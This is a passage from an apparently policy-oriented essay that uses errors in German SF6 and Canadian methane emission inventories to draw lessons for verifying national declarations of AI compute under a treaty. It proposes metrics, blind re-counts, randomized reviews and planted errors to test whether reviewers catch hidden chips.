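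Secrecy makes some of these comparisons impossible. Atmospheric estimates for HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, were more than ten times the inventory figure in 2023. Several countries report this gas only as part of an unspecified mix, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is a real error.

**German windows.** Sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆) is an insulating gas that warms the climate about 24,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Germany reported emissions of 132 tonnes in 2020 and attributed 82 per cent of them to the disposal of old soundproof windows, which manufacturers had filled with the gas. In *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions*, Meixner, Wagenhäuser and colleagues used measurements of the gas in the air to estimate emissions of 112 tonnes, give or take 26, so Germany's total was about right. However, old windows should emit the gas all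 over the country, particularly around cities. Their estimate instead placed 37 per cent of the emissions between 2020 and 2023 in one part of the south-west, which contains the only factory in Europe that makes and recycles SF₆.

All German sources other than windows came to about 24 tonnes in the 2020 inventory. The inversion estimated 59 tonnes for the south-western region alone. A second inversion system, which did not use the two stations most exposed to the region, estimated only 28 tonnes there, so the size of the source is much less certain than its location. Most likely, the inventory overstated emissions from the windows and understated those from the factory, and the errors cancelled out.

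In the final report of a project for the German government, Engel and Meixner (2026) also found that the total was sound but its distribution probably was not. Both worked on the earlier study, so this is not independent confirmation. The German Environment Agency, which is responsible for the inventory, describes the source as confirmed. The mistake matters even though the total was right, because a factory can fix its leaks but nobody knows which old windows contain the gas.

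Canada's inventory understated total methane emissions from oil and gas. Chan, Worthy and colleagues (2020), in *Eight-Year Estimates of Methane Emissions from Oil and Gas Operations*, found from atmospheric measurements that the industry in western Canada emitted nearly twice as much methane as inventories reported. In September and October 2021, a team from Carleton University flew over 508 sites in British Columbia, covering about 60 per cent of the province's active facilities and 10 per cent of its wells. According to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Technical overview of changes to British Columbia’s oil and gas methane emissions* (2024), methane emissions were about three times as high as the inventory's figure for that year. Much of the difference came from compressors, storage tanks and unlit flares.

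The government included the measurements in its 2024 inventory. In *Improving Canada's emissions inventory*, a post for the Environmental Defense Fund, Pottens and Seymour (2024) report that this raised estimates of oil and gas methane over the previous decade by about 26 per cent in Alberta, 25 per cent in British Columbia and 54 per cent in Saskatchewan. The increase for British Columbia is much smaller than the survey's factor of three, perhaps partly because the increase is for a whole decade and suitable measurements began only in 2020.

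The government extended the new estimates back to 1990 using the number of facilities and their production. This assumes that a typical site leaked as much in earlier years as in recent ones. If companies had been repairing leaks in the meantime, earlier emissions were higher than the new figures and the real fall was larger. The government expected to raise its pre-2020 figures again.

Canada's correction also required people who had worked separately to cooperate. For *Hybrid bottom-up and top-down framework resolves discrepancies*, Chan, Vogel and colleagues (2024) brought together the government's inventory compilers and its atmospheric scientists. In a post about the study, *Hybrid Framework for Tracking Canada's Oil and Gas Methane Emissions*, they describe this as a first for Canada. The climate rules don't require countries to compare their inventories with atmospheric estimates,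 but some publish such comparisons voluntarily. Ricardo's *UK NID 2025* (2025), the document that accompanies the British inventory, has an annex on atmospheric estimates. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency published a similar annex, *Annex 6 Ireland NID 2026* (2026).

### How a report can follow every rule and still be wrong

The Canadian and German errors lasted through years of review because reviewers check that a report follows the rules, not that its figures match actual emissions. Suppose a country has 1,000 gas compressors and multiplies that number by an approved factor of 10 tonnes of methane each. A reviewer can confirm the number of compressors, find the source of the factor and repeat the multiplication. The result, 10,000 tonnes, is correct under the rules. But if a few badly maintained compressors leak so much that the true average is 30 tonnes, the country emits 30,000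 tonnes, and no document in the ministry would show it.

Comparing countries would not help if they all used the same factor, because their figures would agree with each other and share the same error. The rules require only that estimates be accurate as far as anyone can judge. Pulles points out that the treaty's definition of accuracy therefore differs from the scientific one, which depends on the true value.

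Compute declarations could go wrong in the same way if a state followed every rule for its registered sites but kept other chips in an unregistered warehouse.

Measurements of the air can help check reported emissions of some gases, but no instrument can measure all the chips in a country. The nearest equivalent is the world total calculated from chip makers' sales. If countries' declarations added up to less than that total, the gap would show that chips were missing but not where, as with a global measurement of a gas. But the total would depend on company records, which people can falsify, unlike the air.

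The Canadian flights over gas facilities did not cover every well, but they covered enough to show that the standard method was wrong. A physical count would provide the same kind of check for a data centre.

### How to judge a compute review

The parties to a treaty should decide how to measure the success of its reviews before the reviews begin, while they can still collect the data. The obvious measure is the gap between the supply of chips and the declared stock, calculated each year in the chip balance. In the earlier example, 15,000 H100-equivalents were missing from a declaration of 150,000. If reviewers find receipts showing that owners scrapped 9,000 of the missing chips, and find another 2,000 in a warehouse, the gap falls from 10 per cent of the declared stock to 2.6 per cent (4,000 ÷ 152,000).

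Reviewers should get credit only for chips they have traced. Otherwise a state could close the gap by declaring 15,000 nonexistent chips at a site that inspectors rarely visit. The treaty body should also keep its original estimate of supply for comparison, so that a later revision of sales figures is not mistaken for an improvement due to review.

Repeat findings would show whether states act on advice, but simply counting them would be misleading. Suppose a state corrects nine faults that together affect 1,000 H100-equivalents and ignores one that affects 15,000. The corrected faults make up 90 per cent of the total but account for only 6 per cent of the affected compute. The treaty body should publish both percentages.

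Pulles suggested that climate reviewers ignore any fault smaller than a third or a half of the uncertainty in the total. This would save effort on honest inventories, but it would be a poor rule for compute. A state that declared 150,000 H100-equivalents with an uncertainty of 11.7 per cent could hide up to 5,850 of them even under the stricter limit of a third. The rule would also let states with less certain figures hide more. A fixed number of chips would be a better threshold.

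A second group of inspectors could re-count a random sample of sites that reviewers had approved, without knowing the first result. If they re-counted 30 sites and found no errors, the treaty body could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 10 per cent of all approved sites had errors. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would require about 300 re-counts with no errors. The second count would have to follow soon after the first, or use records of what had moved between the two counts, because otherwise ordinary deliveries would look like errors.

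The direction of the errors would also be informative. In Pulles's data, revisions went up about as often as down, as one would expect if the errors were mostly random. If errors in compute declarations were equally likely to go either way, the chance that at least 17 of 20 would understate the number of chips would be about 0.13 per cent. Such a result would show that the total was too low, but it would not prove cheating, since it is easier to forget chips than to invent them.

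A compute treaty could also create the comparison group that climate review lacks. At first there would be too few reviewers to examine every site, so the treaty body could choose by lot which sites to review first. Suppose there are 200 sites, and reviewers examine 100 of them in the first year. Inspectors then count the chips at all 200 and compare the counts with the latest declarations. If they find errors at 4 of the reviewed sites and 16 of the others, review has almost certainly helped. If the numbers are 4 and 10, the difference could easily be due to chance.

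Drawing lots among sites would work even if the treaty had only a few members, but the comparison would tend to understate the effect of review. Owners in the unreviewed group would know their turn was coming and might tidy up their records early.

None of these counts would test whether reviewers can find a site that is not on the list. To test that, a volunteer government could set up a small unregistered cluster and tell only a few officials of the treaty body, who would keep it from the reviewers. It could also plant false entries in its declaration. If reviewers found 14 out of 20 planted errors, their detection rate for errors of that kind would be 70 per cent. The rate for deliberate cheating would probably be lower, because a cheating government would try harder than a volunteer to avoid detection.
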